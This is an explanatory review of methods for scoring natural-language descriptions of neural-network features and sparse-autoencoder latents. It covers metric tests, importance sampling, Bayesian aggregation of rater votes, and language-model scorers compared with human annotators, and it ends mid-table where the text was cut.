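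The researchers scaled every metric to run from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of features in both tests. They ran the tests on idealized features that match their concept perfectly and on real ones in eight settings, including image classifiers and the language model GPT-2.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), IoU, F1-score |
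| Miss descriptions that are too broad | recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top and random inputs |
| Miss descriptions that are too narrow | precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Miss both | accuracy, Spearman rank correlation, Spearman correlation on top and random inputs |
| Inconclusive | weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

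Only five of the 18 metrics pass. Recall never caught an overly broad description, because adding labels can't reduce the number of active inputs that show the concept. The mean activation difference is the feature's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. If a feature is equally active on all dogs, its average on poodles is as high as its average on dogs, so the description "poodles" scores almost as high as "dogs".

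Real concepts don't broaden or narrow at random, and a feature that responds to dogs may well respond slightly to wolves. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier, using broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The same metrics passed, so the random labels seem to be a fair substitute for real categories.

### Why rare concepts defeat accuracy and AUC

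Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the description and the feature agree, whether both are present or both absent. It is a sensible measure for a concept found in half of the inputs, but problematic for rare ones.

Suppose exactly 100 of 100,000 photographs activate a feature, and we compare three descriptions of it. The first fits 50 of those 100 photographs and no others, the second fits all 100 and no others, and the third fits all 100 plus another 100 that don't activate the feature.

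| Metric | Too narrow (fits 50) | Correct (fits 100) | Too broad (fits 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1-score | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

Accuracy differs little between the descriptions, because nearly all the photographs neither activate the feature nor fit any of the descriptions, and each of these counts as a success. Even "unicorn" has an accuracy of 0.999 if it fits none of the photographs.

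AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a higher concept score than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. It falls for the narrow description because half of the active photographs now tie with the inactive ones. But it barely changes for the broad description, whose 100 mistakes are a tiny share of the 99,900 inactive photographs. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, fails to expose the broad description for the same reason.

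The many inputs where the concept is absent and the feature is inactive affect IoU, F1 and correlation little or not at all, so their penalties stay about the same however rare the concept is. This matters a great deal for sparse autoencoder latents, because training keeps most of them inactive on most inputs. Many of the failing metrics did much better on concepts found in at least 5 percent of bird photographs.

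A good metric can also fail if the inputs are badly chosen. Some evaluations of language-model features calculate correlation on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs. The NeuronEval tests used 25 of each. In the example above, only about one in 40 such samples would include any of the broad description's 100 mistakes among its 25 random photographs. Correlation on these samples is therefore nearly as poor as recall at detecting broad descriptions. On real features, it detected the added labels only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for correlation on all inputs.

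Evaluations with generated images, such as CoSy, have the reverse problem. They generate pictures from the description and compare how strongly these and ordinary pictures activate the feature. If the description is "dog," the generated pictures count as dogs and the ordinary ones as something else, even though some of the ordinary ones show dogs, so the concept vector is missing labels from the start. Such evaluations sensibly tend to use metrics that ignore missing labels, but those metrics also can't distinguish "poodle" from "dog." Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only to measure precision, measuring recall with human raters, and combining the two in an F1-score.

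### Passing the tests is not enough

The researchers call their tests necessary but not sufficient. They also compared the metrics more directly, using features whose correct description they already knew, mostly final-layer neurons that each stand for one class. They used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description, then measured how well it ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. A value of 1 means every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one. Across ten settings, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Recall averaged 0.67 and Spearman correlation 0.09.

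Recall's average score hides a large difference between two tests. When the candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet class names, recall scored 0.999, as good as nearly any other metric. When the researchers added neurons and descriptions for broader categories, it fell to 0.08, while correlation still scored 0.94. A study that offers raters only specific alternatives could therefore make recall look reliable, because the weakness appears only when the candidates include a broader description.

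Final-layer neurons may behave differently from those in the middle of a network, so the exact ranking is less certain than the test failures. The metrics that passed also have faults. Cosine similarity depends on the feature's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to all activations of some bird-attribute neurons, a change the next layer could easily compensate for, the cosine similarity score in the same comparison fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05. The correlation score didn't change, because correlation subtracts the averages first.

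IoU and F1 depend on the cutoff the evaluator sets between active and inactive. On the final layer of a classifier for places, they detected the removed labels for only 57 percent of neurons, although their average over all settings was above 90 percent. A very high cutoff can cause these misses. If only 10 of 100 pictures showing a concept count as active, the IoU is 0.10, and removing half of the labels lowers it to about 0.09. If six of the 10 active pictures happen to keep their labels, the IoU rises to 0.11.

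Correlation needs no cutoff on the activations, but it isn't always highest for the description that covers the largest number of active inputs. Suppose the pet feature has an activation of 9 on each dog, 3 on the cat and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is then 0.96 for "dog" and 0.87 for "pet." IoU is higher for "pet" if the cutoff is 1 and for "dog" if it is 5. Neither ranking is wrong, because the feature responds to pets in general but most strongly to dogs. A single word can't convey both facts, but a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 1 × cat could.

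### Sampling the inputs that matter

Recall is popular partly because raters need to look only at the inputs that activate the feature, whereas correlation requires labels for inputs of every kind. According to the 2025 NeuronEval paper, no human study of feature descriptions had yet used a metric that passes both tests. The same group then ran such a study and reported it in *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

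Having three people label all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set for one description of one feature costs $600, at six cents for 15 judgments. A few thousand features would cost around a million dollars. Labeling a small random sample instead doesn't work well for rare concepts. Each ImageNet class makes up a thousandth of the images, so a random sample of 180 would contain no example of a given class about 84 percent of the time.

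Some images also contribute far more to the correlation than others. Let A be an image's activation minus the average activation, divided by the standard deviation, and let C be its concept label standardized the same way. The correlation is the average of A × C over all images. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for exactly the 1 percent of images that show a concept. Then A × C is 99 for each of those images and 0.01 for each of the rest. An image that activated the feature without showing the concept, or the reverse, would have a product of about −1. Images with neither are by far the most common, and labeling one of them provides almost no information about the correlation.

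Importance sampling takes advantage of this by picking informative images more often and then correcting for the imbalance. For a sample of *m* images, the estimate is

r ≈ (1/m) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · Aᵢ · Cᵢ

Here p(x) is the probability of picking image x if all images were equally likely, and q(x) is the probability actually used. An image that is ten times as likely to be picked under q as under p counts for a tenth as much. The samples of top and random inputs lack this correction. The estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to |A · C|, but that requires knowing the labels, which the raters are supposed to supply.

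*Beyond Top Activations* fills the gap with guesses from SigLIP, the image-and-text model that also supplies concept probabilities for the linear descriptions:

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

The second term gives every image some chance of selection, so an image that SigLIP misjudges can still enter the sample. It also limits each image's weight to five times what it would be under uniform sampling. In the group's simulations, this method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling while using about a thirteenth as many images.

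Inaccurate predictions from SigLIP make the sampling less efficient, but they don't necessarily bias it. With 180 images, sampling guided by SigLIP had an average relative error of 9 percent for concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly, compared with 68 percent for uniform sampling. For concepts that SigLIP detects little better than chance, both methods had an error of 27 percent.

### Two people say yes

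The raters make mistakes too. Oikarinen and colleagues gave an error rate of 13 percent in the 2025 workshop version of their study and about 23 percent in the published version. At the higher rate, random mistakes alone could have lowered a true agreement of 0.96 to the 0.75 that Kuwajima and colleagues measured, which makes their ratio even harder to interpret.

For rare concepts, an error rate of 23 percent is a serious problem. Suppose a concept appears in 1,000 of 100,000 images, two raters judge every image, and each errs independently 23 percent of the time. Both say yes to 593 of the images that show the concept and to 5,237 of the 99,000 that don't. An image with two yes votes therefore has only a 10 percent chance of showing the concept. A third yes vote raises the chance to 27 percent. Even at the earlier error rate of 13 percent, the chance would be only 31 percent with two yes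 votes and 75 percent with three.

A majority vote ignores all this and would count the concept as present in each of those images. With two yes votes and one no, the chance is about 3 percent. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule instead, which combines the votes with a prior, the probability that the concept was present before anyone voted:

P(present | votes) = π · L₁ / (π · L₁ + (1 − π) · L₀)

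Here π is the prior, L₁ is the probability of these votes if the concept is present, and L₀ is their probability if it is absent. For two yes votes, L₁ is 0.77² and L₀ is 0.23². The result, a number between 0 and 1, goes into the concept vector.

The researchers tried two priors. The uniform prior is 0.05 for every image, which gives a 37 percent chance that the concept is present after two yes votes and 66 percent after three. That prior is too high for a concept that appears in 1 percent of images, but values from 0.02 to 0.2 gave similar accuracy, mainly because changing the prior scales most entries by about the same factor, and correlation does not depend on scale. The other prior is SigLIP's estimate for each image, which the raters' votes then adjust.

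Raters probably don't err independently and equally often on every image, as the rule assumes. In a trial with known ImageNet classes, nine raters judged each image and Fleiss' kappa was 0.395. If raters had erred independently at the same rate of 23 percent, kappa could not have exceeded 0.29. The mistakes must have been concentrated on certain images or gone mostly in one direction. If most people misjudge some images, a third yes vote adds less evidence than the rule implies. A version in which each image has its own error rate was slightly less accurate when tested, perhaps because even nine votes are too few to estimate that rate.

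More careful raters would help more than a better formula. Three of the study's researchers rated a sample from the same trial and reached a kappa of 0.774.

The combination of selective sampling and Bayes' rule made the main study affordable. Three raters judged 180 images for each of 1,000 pairs of a feature and a description, at a cost of $2,160. The researchers estimate that uniform sampling with majority votes would have needed about $90,000 to be equally accurate. (The corresponding figures in the earlier version were $720 and $108,000, for two raters and 90 images per pair.)

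Each individual score still has a fair amount of error. From their trial, the researchers expected a typical error of about 20 percent of the correlation when using SigLIP's prior and 25 percent when using the uniform prior. The study can compare methods by averaging over many features, but relying on its score for any single description would be risky.

### Which descriptions fit best

The study compared five ways of writing descriptions, using 100 randomly chosen features from each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The five were CLIP-Dissect; INVERT, which picks the concept with the best inverse AUC; DnD, which has a language model write the description; MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments; and Linear Explanations, the weighted-sum method. Linear Explanations was limited to one concept here so that all five methods gave short descriptions.

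The table gives the average correlation for the two networks. In the first column, SigLIP replaces the raters entirely, and the researchers scored more features than in the human study for every method except MAIA.

| Method | SigLIP alone | Raters with SigLIP's prior | Raters with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.188 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
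| INVERT | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations ranks first and CLIP-Dissect second in every column. According to the researchers, Linear Explanations does best because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* likewise finds that describing a feature from its extreme activations misses information in its lower activations.

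The two methods built on language models did worse than expected. The researchers say these methods focus on top-activating images and so produce descriptions that are too specific. The descriptions also vary more in quality. MAIA wrote "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one channel, the best description anyone found for it, but wrote "Undetermined Selectivity" for some others. MAIA would also need about 255 hours to describe the ResNet-50 layer, compared with about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

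These results may not hold for language models in general. MAIA used GPT-4o and DnD used a small Llama model, both from 2024 and far less capable than the models of 2026. The study also didn't include any sparse autoencoder latents. The researchers think language-model methods might do better on those, because a latent with a single meaning is less likely to respond to other concepts at lower activations.

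Even the best scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the feature's activations. Rater errors are part of the reason. If a single rater with an error rate of 23 percent labeled every image for a concept found in 1 percent of them, even a perfect description would score only 0.13. A majority vote of three such raters would raise that to 0.21. The real loss is probably smaller, because people rarely see a concept in images that clearly lack it, but it could still be large.

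Rater mistakes can't fully explain the low scores, because SigLIP alone also produces them. Its scores are higher when descriptions are allowed to contain several concepts. For Linear Explanations, the average rises from 0.24 to 0.38 on ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 on the vision transformer. One ResNet-50 channel responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could fit it well. Some of the vision transformer's features are much clearer. One seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibexes, and a description of it scored above 0.5.

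### SigLIP's part in the result

The study uses SigLIP at nearly every stage. It used SigLIP's scores to choose the five methods that raters would evaluate, and it uses SigLIP to guide the choice of images and to supply one of the two priors. The winning method, Linear Explanations, also fits its descriptions to SigLIP's concept probabilities. If SigLIP mistakes wolves for dogs, Linear Explanations may describe a wolf detector as "dog," and an evaluation that relies on SigLIP may rate that description as accurate.

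The choice of images is the least worrying of these roles, because the importance-sampling weights correct for it. The prior, however, can override the raters. If SigLIP gives a concept a probability of 99 percent and all three raters say no, Bayes' rule still leaves a 73 percent chance that the concept is present. The first two columns of the table are therefore not independent, so their similarity doesn't show that people agree with SigLIP.

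The uniform prior provides a fairer comparison. With it, Linear Explanations' average is 17 percent higher than CLIP-Dissect's, compared with 45 percent higher under SigLIP's prior. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time on ResNet-50 and about 43 percent of the time on the vision transformer. Rater mistakes lower all the scores in the last column, but they shouldn't favor CLIP-Dissect unless its concepts are more common. So SigLIP's prior probably exaggerates Linear Explanations' lead. The human votes alone don't establish that Linear Explanations is better than CLIP-Dissect, but they do put it ahead of the other three methods on both networks.

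The group's t-tests treat the scores of the two methods as separate samples, even though both methods described the same 200 features. Some features are much easier to describe than others, which adds variation unrelated to the methods. Comparing the two scores feature by feature would remove this variation and might show a difference that the published tests did not detect.

Another experiment tests the descriptions without using SigLIP's scores. The researchers took the name of a class that ResNet-50 had never trained on, found the channel whose description was closest to it in meaning, and measured how well that channel detected the class. Better descriptions should lead to better detectors. On the ten classes of the image collection CIFAR-10, the descriptions from Linear Explanations gave an average AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for DnD.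 Linear Explanations also came first on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, by a smaller margin, and was nearly tied with CLIP-Dissect on 365 kinds of places.

One version of Linear Explanations learns from human annotations instead of SigLIP's probabilities. In the automatic comparison, it scored 0.18 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect, and 0.27 on the vision transformer, well above CLIP-Dissect. Raters never judged its descriptions. Having them do so would cost about $430 at the study's prices. A clear lead under the uniform prior would show that fitting the whole range of activations helps even when the descriptions are produced without SigLIP.

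## Can machines stand in for human raters?

Human ratings are affordable for a few hundred features, but dictionaries contain far more. The language model Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and researchers have published a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents for each layer, or 5.5 million in total. Crowd workers' ratings would cost about $12 million at $2.16 per description, the price in the importance-sampling study of image features. An expert who spent 50 seconds on each latent would need 38 working years, and would have to repeat the work for every new set of autoencoders.

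Language models are much cheaper than human raters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that one of their methods costs $588 per 100,000 features. At that rate, all 5.5 million features would cost about $32,000.

The language model that tests a description is called the scorer. In most methods, it predicts activations from the description rather than rating the description, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. This task is closer to that of Borowski and colleagues' participants, who predicted which photograph would activate a channel, than to that of Kuwajima and colleagues' raters, who agreed or disagreed with a phrase.

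### Predicting every activation

Later work builds on simulation scoring, a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe neurons from their top-activating text. To score each description, GPT-4 used it to predict how active the neuron would be at every token of a text, without seeing the real activations. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

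EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't." Suppose the description is "the word *stop*," and the text is "Don't stop at the bus stop," counted as six tokens. The feature is active only on the first "stop," but the scorer predicts activity on both, so the correlation is 0.63. Most texts would not reveal the mistake, because nearly every "stop" in the feature's top-activating texts follows "don't" or "won't," and random texts rarely contain the word. The same description could therefore score close to 1 on those texts. For this reason, EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased toward recall. In the NeuronEval tests, correlation on a mix of top and random inputs also often failed to detect descriptions that were too broad.

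Bills and colleagues' method produced a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reports in a summary of the work that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8. Many of the neurons are probably polysemantic, so the low scores don't show that the scoring failed.

Contractors provided a human baseline by writing and evaluating descriptions themselves. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than theirs. The simulations hadn't reached human performance either, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). The contractors also preferred higher-scoring descriptions. This check mattered because the same model wrote and read the descriptions, so it could have used wording that helped it predict activations but meant little to a person.

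Models have since come closer to matching people at writing feature descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's.

A description can get a high simulation score and still be inexact. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions under a stricter reading, that a neuron should activate on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the descriptions to which the method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

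### Choosing excerpts and checking marked words

Most SAE latents are inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether a latent is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the number for each token with a yes or no.

In detection, the scorer reads a description and five short excerpts in random order, then answers 1 for each excerpt it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the others. The instructions include a sample with the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The table shows the sample's answers next to invented activations.

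| Excerpt, shortened | Answer | Is the feature active? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | 1 | yes |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | no |
| A defensive end speaks at a media day | 0 | yes |
| Videos that are not eligible for ads | 0 | no |
| A line with Byron Bell at tackle | 1 | yes |

Four of the five answers are right, for a score of 0.8. The real test uses 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't, so guessing would score 0.5.

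This mistake may come from the description rather than the scorer. Neither a defensive end nor a tackle is a tight end, but both are football positions, and in the sample one counts as a match and the other does not. When a description uses the word "specifically" without making clear what it excludes, human and machine readers alike have to guess.

In fuzzing, some words in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether all the marked words fit the description. In some excerpts the marked words are the ones that activated the feature, and in others they are words that did not activate it. The score is again the share of correct answers.

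Scores for the same description can differ sharply between tests. One latent's description refers to verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal writing. It scores 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognizes a marked "is" as a linking verb. But it scores 0.43 on detection, because so many English sentences contain a linking verb that the description hardly helps to pick out the right excerpts. Another latent, for web addresses that contain a query, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer can recognize a web address but can't tell which part of it activates the latent.

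Paulo and colleagues also included a control that Kuwajima and colleagues' study lacked, in which the scorer received random descriptions. Their median score was 0.51 on both tests, compared with about 0.75 for real descriptions. The scorer seems stricter than the crowd workers who rated CLIP-Dissect's descriptions.

However, the excerpts that don't activate the feature come from random text, which makes them easy to reject. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1 percent of excerpts, and its description fits all of those plus 1 percent of the rest. A perfect reader would score 99.5 percent on detection. Yet the description's precision would be low, because the feature would be active on only 9 percent of the excerpts that fit it. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest taking the inactive excerpts from similar features instead. They cite work in which a significant fraction of descriptions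 couldn't distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

### Four measures in place of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores how well a description fits a feature on four measures, each from 0 to 1. Each measure uses the feature's activations and a language model, which either writes texts or judges them.

| Measure | What the language model does | How the score is computed |
|---|---|---|
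| Clarity | Writes new texts from the description | Compares activations on these texts with those on ordinary texts |
| Responsiveness | Rates whether existing texts show the concept: no, partly or clearly | Compares activations on the "clearly" and "no" texts |
| Purity | Uses the same ratings | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | Rates what the network writes while researchers change the feature's activation | Largest increase in texts that show the concept |

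Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

|2P − 1|

Here each pair has one text with the concept and one without, and P is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept activates the feature more. If that happens in 90 percent of pairs, the score is 0.8. Ties need to count as half, because otherwise a latent that stayed inactive on every text would get a perfect score. NeuronEval calls P inverse AUC, so both measures can fail to detect that a description is too narrow, such as "poodles" for a feature that responds to all dogs.

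Purity can catch this error. It ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation. For each text that shows the concept, it calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that show it, then averages these shares. If the first and third of four texts show the concept, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If the second and fourth do, it is (1/2 + 2/4)/2, or 0.5. For the description "poodles," texts about other dogs would rank near the top without showing the concept, which would lower purity.

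Faithfulness is the only one of the four that concerns the network's output. Its score is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of texts that show the concept with the feature switched off and R is the highest share that any change to the feature produces. The score is zero if no change to the feature raises the share above R₀.

Comparing scores across the measures can indicate what is wrong with a description. Puri and colleagues discuss a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt." The description scores high on responsiveness and purity because the texts that activate the feature contain the word, but it scores low on clarity, presumably because a model asked for texts about belts rarely produces the idiom.

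They also found that descriptions with high simulation scores can have low purity. An earlier group had trained an explainer on the descriptions with the best simulation scores and used it to describe neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the explainer's descriptions had low purity. Selecting the 10% with the highest simulation scores raised clarity and responsiveness only marginally and lowered purity. A model trained to do well on one score may learn to write descriptions that do well on that score but not on other measures.

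The choice of score can change conclusions about dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had higher scores, but when Puri and colleagues went from 16,000 latents to 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, and responsiveness and purity fell too. The two groups used different versions of the network and different texts. But latents in a large dictionary also tend to be more specific, so they need more exact descriptions, and exactness adds little to the score in a test against random excerpts.

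### How 97.3 percent and 0.74 can both be true

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions fit individual excerpts, on a scale from 1 to 4, and averaged the ratings for each of 81 features. The rank correlation with these averages was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 features, the order of the three methods could easily be due to chance. The highest rating meant that the description "describes the activation of the tokens," which suggests that people saw only excerpts that activated the feature. If so, the human ratings measured recall, and a scorer that was better at identifying overly broad descriptions would have agreed less with those ratings.

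The language model's judgments need checking as well. For FADE, Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings with GPT-4o's instead of people's. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating 88.6 percent of the time. But GPT-4o had rated 84.5 percent of the texts as not showing the concept, so always answering "no" would have matched its ratings nearly as often. On texts that GPT-4o rated as partly showing the concept, GPT-4o mini agreed less than half the time.

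Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with people in *C2R*, which introduces a way of training sparse autoencoders. They used GPT-5-mini to test descriptions of the autoencoders' latents with a form of detection. GPT-5-mini read a description and 15 excerpts and listed the excerpts that should activate the latent. Its score for the latent was the share of excerpts it got right. Three annotators did the same task for 30 latents, making 450 predictions each.

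| Annotator | Same prediction as GPT-5-mini | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

The high match isn't just a result of everyone answering "no." In the sample prompt that Jin and colleagues print, about a third of the excerpts fit the description. If that is typical, chance agreement would be about 56 percent, and 97.3 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.94.

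The correlation is lower because it measures whether the same latents get high scores from both raters, rather than how often their predictions match. A match of 97.3 percent leaves 12 disagreements among 450 predictions. Each prediction is a yes or a no, so when two raters disagree, one is right and the other is wrong, and their scores for that latent move apart by 1/15, or 0.067. That change is small, but it affects the correlation because most scores are close together, at around 0.9.

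Suppose GPT-5-mini gets all 15 excerpts right for half of the 30 latents and 14 right for the other half. An annotator's score differs by one excerpt on 12 latents, six in each half. The match is still 97.3 percent, but the correlation is only 0.2. If the scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same 12 disagreements would leave a correlation of about 0.96. One would expect a correlation of 0.74 if the standard deviation were about 0.06, which is less than one excerpt in 15.

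GPT-5-mini can replace these annotators for estimating an average, but it is less reliable for deciding which of two well-described latents has the better description. Fifteen excerpts are too few for that decision, whether a person or a model rates them. Averages can agree even when individual scores are noisy. For example, scores from SigLIP and from crowd workers put the same two image methods first and second. Jin and colleagues likewise found that scores from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini put five kinds of autoencoder in the same order, but the averages of the top two kinds differed by only 0.003 to 0.006, which is too little to matter.

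People and machines also seem to make the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini's average score was about 0.92 for the two kinds of autoencoder from which the 30 latents came, so it was wrong about 8 percent of the time. If it did equally well on the 30 latents, it was wrong far more often than it disagreed with the annotators, and both were wrong on at least 5 percent of the predictions. Asking a person as well would then have failed to catch most of the machine's errors, perhaps because the excerpts used to describe the latent had misled both.

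The annotators didn't judge GPT-5-mini's descriptions. They looked at the activating excerpts, wrote a description of their own and predicted from that. The comparison therefore shows that people working alone and models working alone reach similar predictions. It leaves open whether a person who reads the machine's description would predict the same activations as the machine does. (The two annotators who checked DAFI did judge the machine's own text, and their pass decisions mostly matched the model's.)

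### Using judgments people have already made

Another way to reduce the need for human raters is to use existing annotations, as Network Dissection did. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to autoencoders for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. For each annotated attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, they look for the latents whose activity best matches the annotations, as measured by F1-score.

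Several latents may share one attribute, so the method builds a group of them. It starts with the latent that matches best, removes the images that this latent covers, and looks for the latent that best matches the rest. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves the F1-score. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. This works well if one latent covers striped bellies on sparrows and another covers them on woodpeckers. It works less well in a case that Klotz and colleagues mention, where one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies, because the group would be active for every plain belly.

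A large dictionary is also more likely to contain a match by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

Matching alone can't show whether a latent responds to the belly or to something that often appears with it, such as a certain kind of background. Klotz and colleagues generated pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the latents matched to "striped belly" should switch on and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off. If the "striped belly" latents switch on in three of four pairs and stay inactive in both images of the fourth, their average change is 0.75.

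Of the measures Klotz and colleagues tried, only the matching score and the score based on image pairs reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed attribute in the image pairs, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes.

Because people supplied the annotations, the result doesn't depend on how a language model would classify a striped belly. But the list of concepts is fixed, so a latent for something nobody annotated can't get credit. The method also matches latents to attributes without testing any free-text descriptions. Changing one attribute at a time would be an excellent way to test such descriptions too. For the imaginary feature that responds to ears, a picture of a spaniel with its ears hidden would quickly show whether "fur" was right.

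### When one model writes and marks

In current practice, the same model often both writes a description and tests it. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a program that recognizes AI-written text from SAE latents, so that an instructor or reviewer can see which latents led to a decision. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a description of each latent, then uses it to rank 50 documents by how strongly they should activate that latent. The strictest version of the detector uses only latents for which this ranking has a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activations, and no person checks the descriptions at that step.

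Checking the model's predictions against real activations limits how much it can inflate its own score. If it describes a latent as "formal tone" and the latent responds to something else, its predictions will be poor. But the model might use "formal tone" for a particular pattern of sentences and interpret the phrase the same way when it makes its predictions. The score would then be high, but the description would still mislead an instructor who understood the words differently. Puri and colleagues mention a related bias. A model may describe a feature that responds to a concept in English text by naming only the concept, and mention the language only if it isn't English. A scorer with the same habit wouldn't detect the omission.

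A scorer from a different company would reduce the problem, though models trained on similar text may share habits. The better check is to have people predict activations from the machine's descriptions. This check matters most for specialist concepts. Jin and colleagues' annotators had high-school-level English. Also, if 3 percent of latents respond to specialist material, a sample of 30 has a 40 percent chance of containing none. A strong language model probably handles organic chemistry better than a crowd worker does, so it may well be the better scorer for those latents. Its predictions can be checked against the activations without a chemist, but only a chemist can judge whether chemists would interpret the description as the model does.

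Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that uses human judgment without requiring people to read everything. It collects a description of each latent from each of three models, and tests each description with detection, fuzzing and a comparison of word meanings. The user then sorts a small selection of latents into five categories: the description is good, it misses a pattern in the wording, it misses a pattern in the context, the latent has no coherent pattern, or the latent splits a concept arbitrarily with another latent. A simple classifier extends the user's decisions to the remaining latents.

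Three experts used the tool on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, and each needed about two hours. One of them found a latent that responds to words beginning with "sta," such as "station" and "static," but not to "state," which has its own latent. The descriptions of both were accurate, and the expert saw the arbitrary split only by comparing the two latents.

The researchers compared the experts with a rule that used only automatic measures, such as the description scores. Of the latents without a coherent pattern, the rule identified 10 percent and passed 58 percent as well explained. In their sessions, the experts identified 67 to 87 percent. The rule was a weak baseline because by default it passed descriptions with an average score above 0.35, although guessing would score 0.5. The reference answers also came from one of the researchers, who had consulted a language model's labels. Even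 so, the result is a reason not to treat a passing score as proof that a latent has a meaning.

Using a classifier to extend the experts' decisions worked badly. On overall accuracy across the five categories, the labels experts assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those the classifier added scored 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts' work gave 0.62, compared with about 0.4 for each session alone, mainly because it replaced the classifier's guesses with more labels assigned by hand. The tool also doesn't correct faulty descriptions. If the descriptions of a latent have missed a shared prefix, the user can record that, but someone still has to write a better description and test it.

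## Does the result stay the same when the analysis is repeated?

A description and its score depend partly on choices unrelated to the feature, such as which excerpts the explainer reads. If another group repeats the analysis with different choices, that group may get a different score for the same description, or a different description of the same feature. If the group also trains its own sparse autoencoder, it may not find the feature.

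### Same words, different score

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when only the procedure does. They used SAE latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers varied one choice at a time, with up to 267 features per test:

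- the corpus (the Pile and C4, which are general text collections, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub)
- the sample (five random draws of ten excerpts from the 100 on which the feature is most active)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording (the original description and three paraphrases)

For each choice, they calculated the ICC, which here is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. They treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one of at least 0.75 as good. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

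| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
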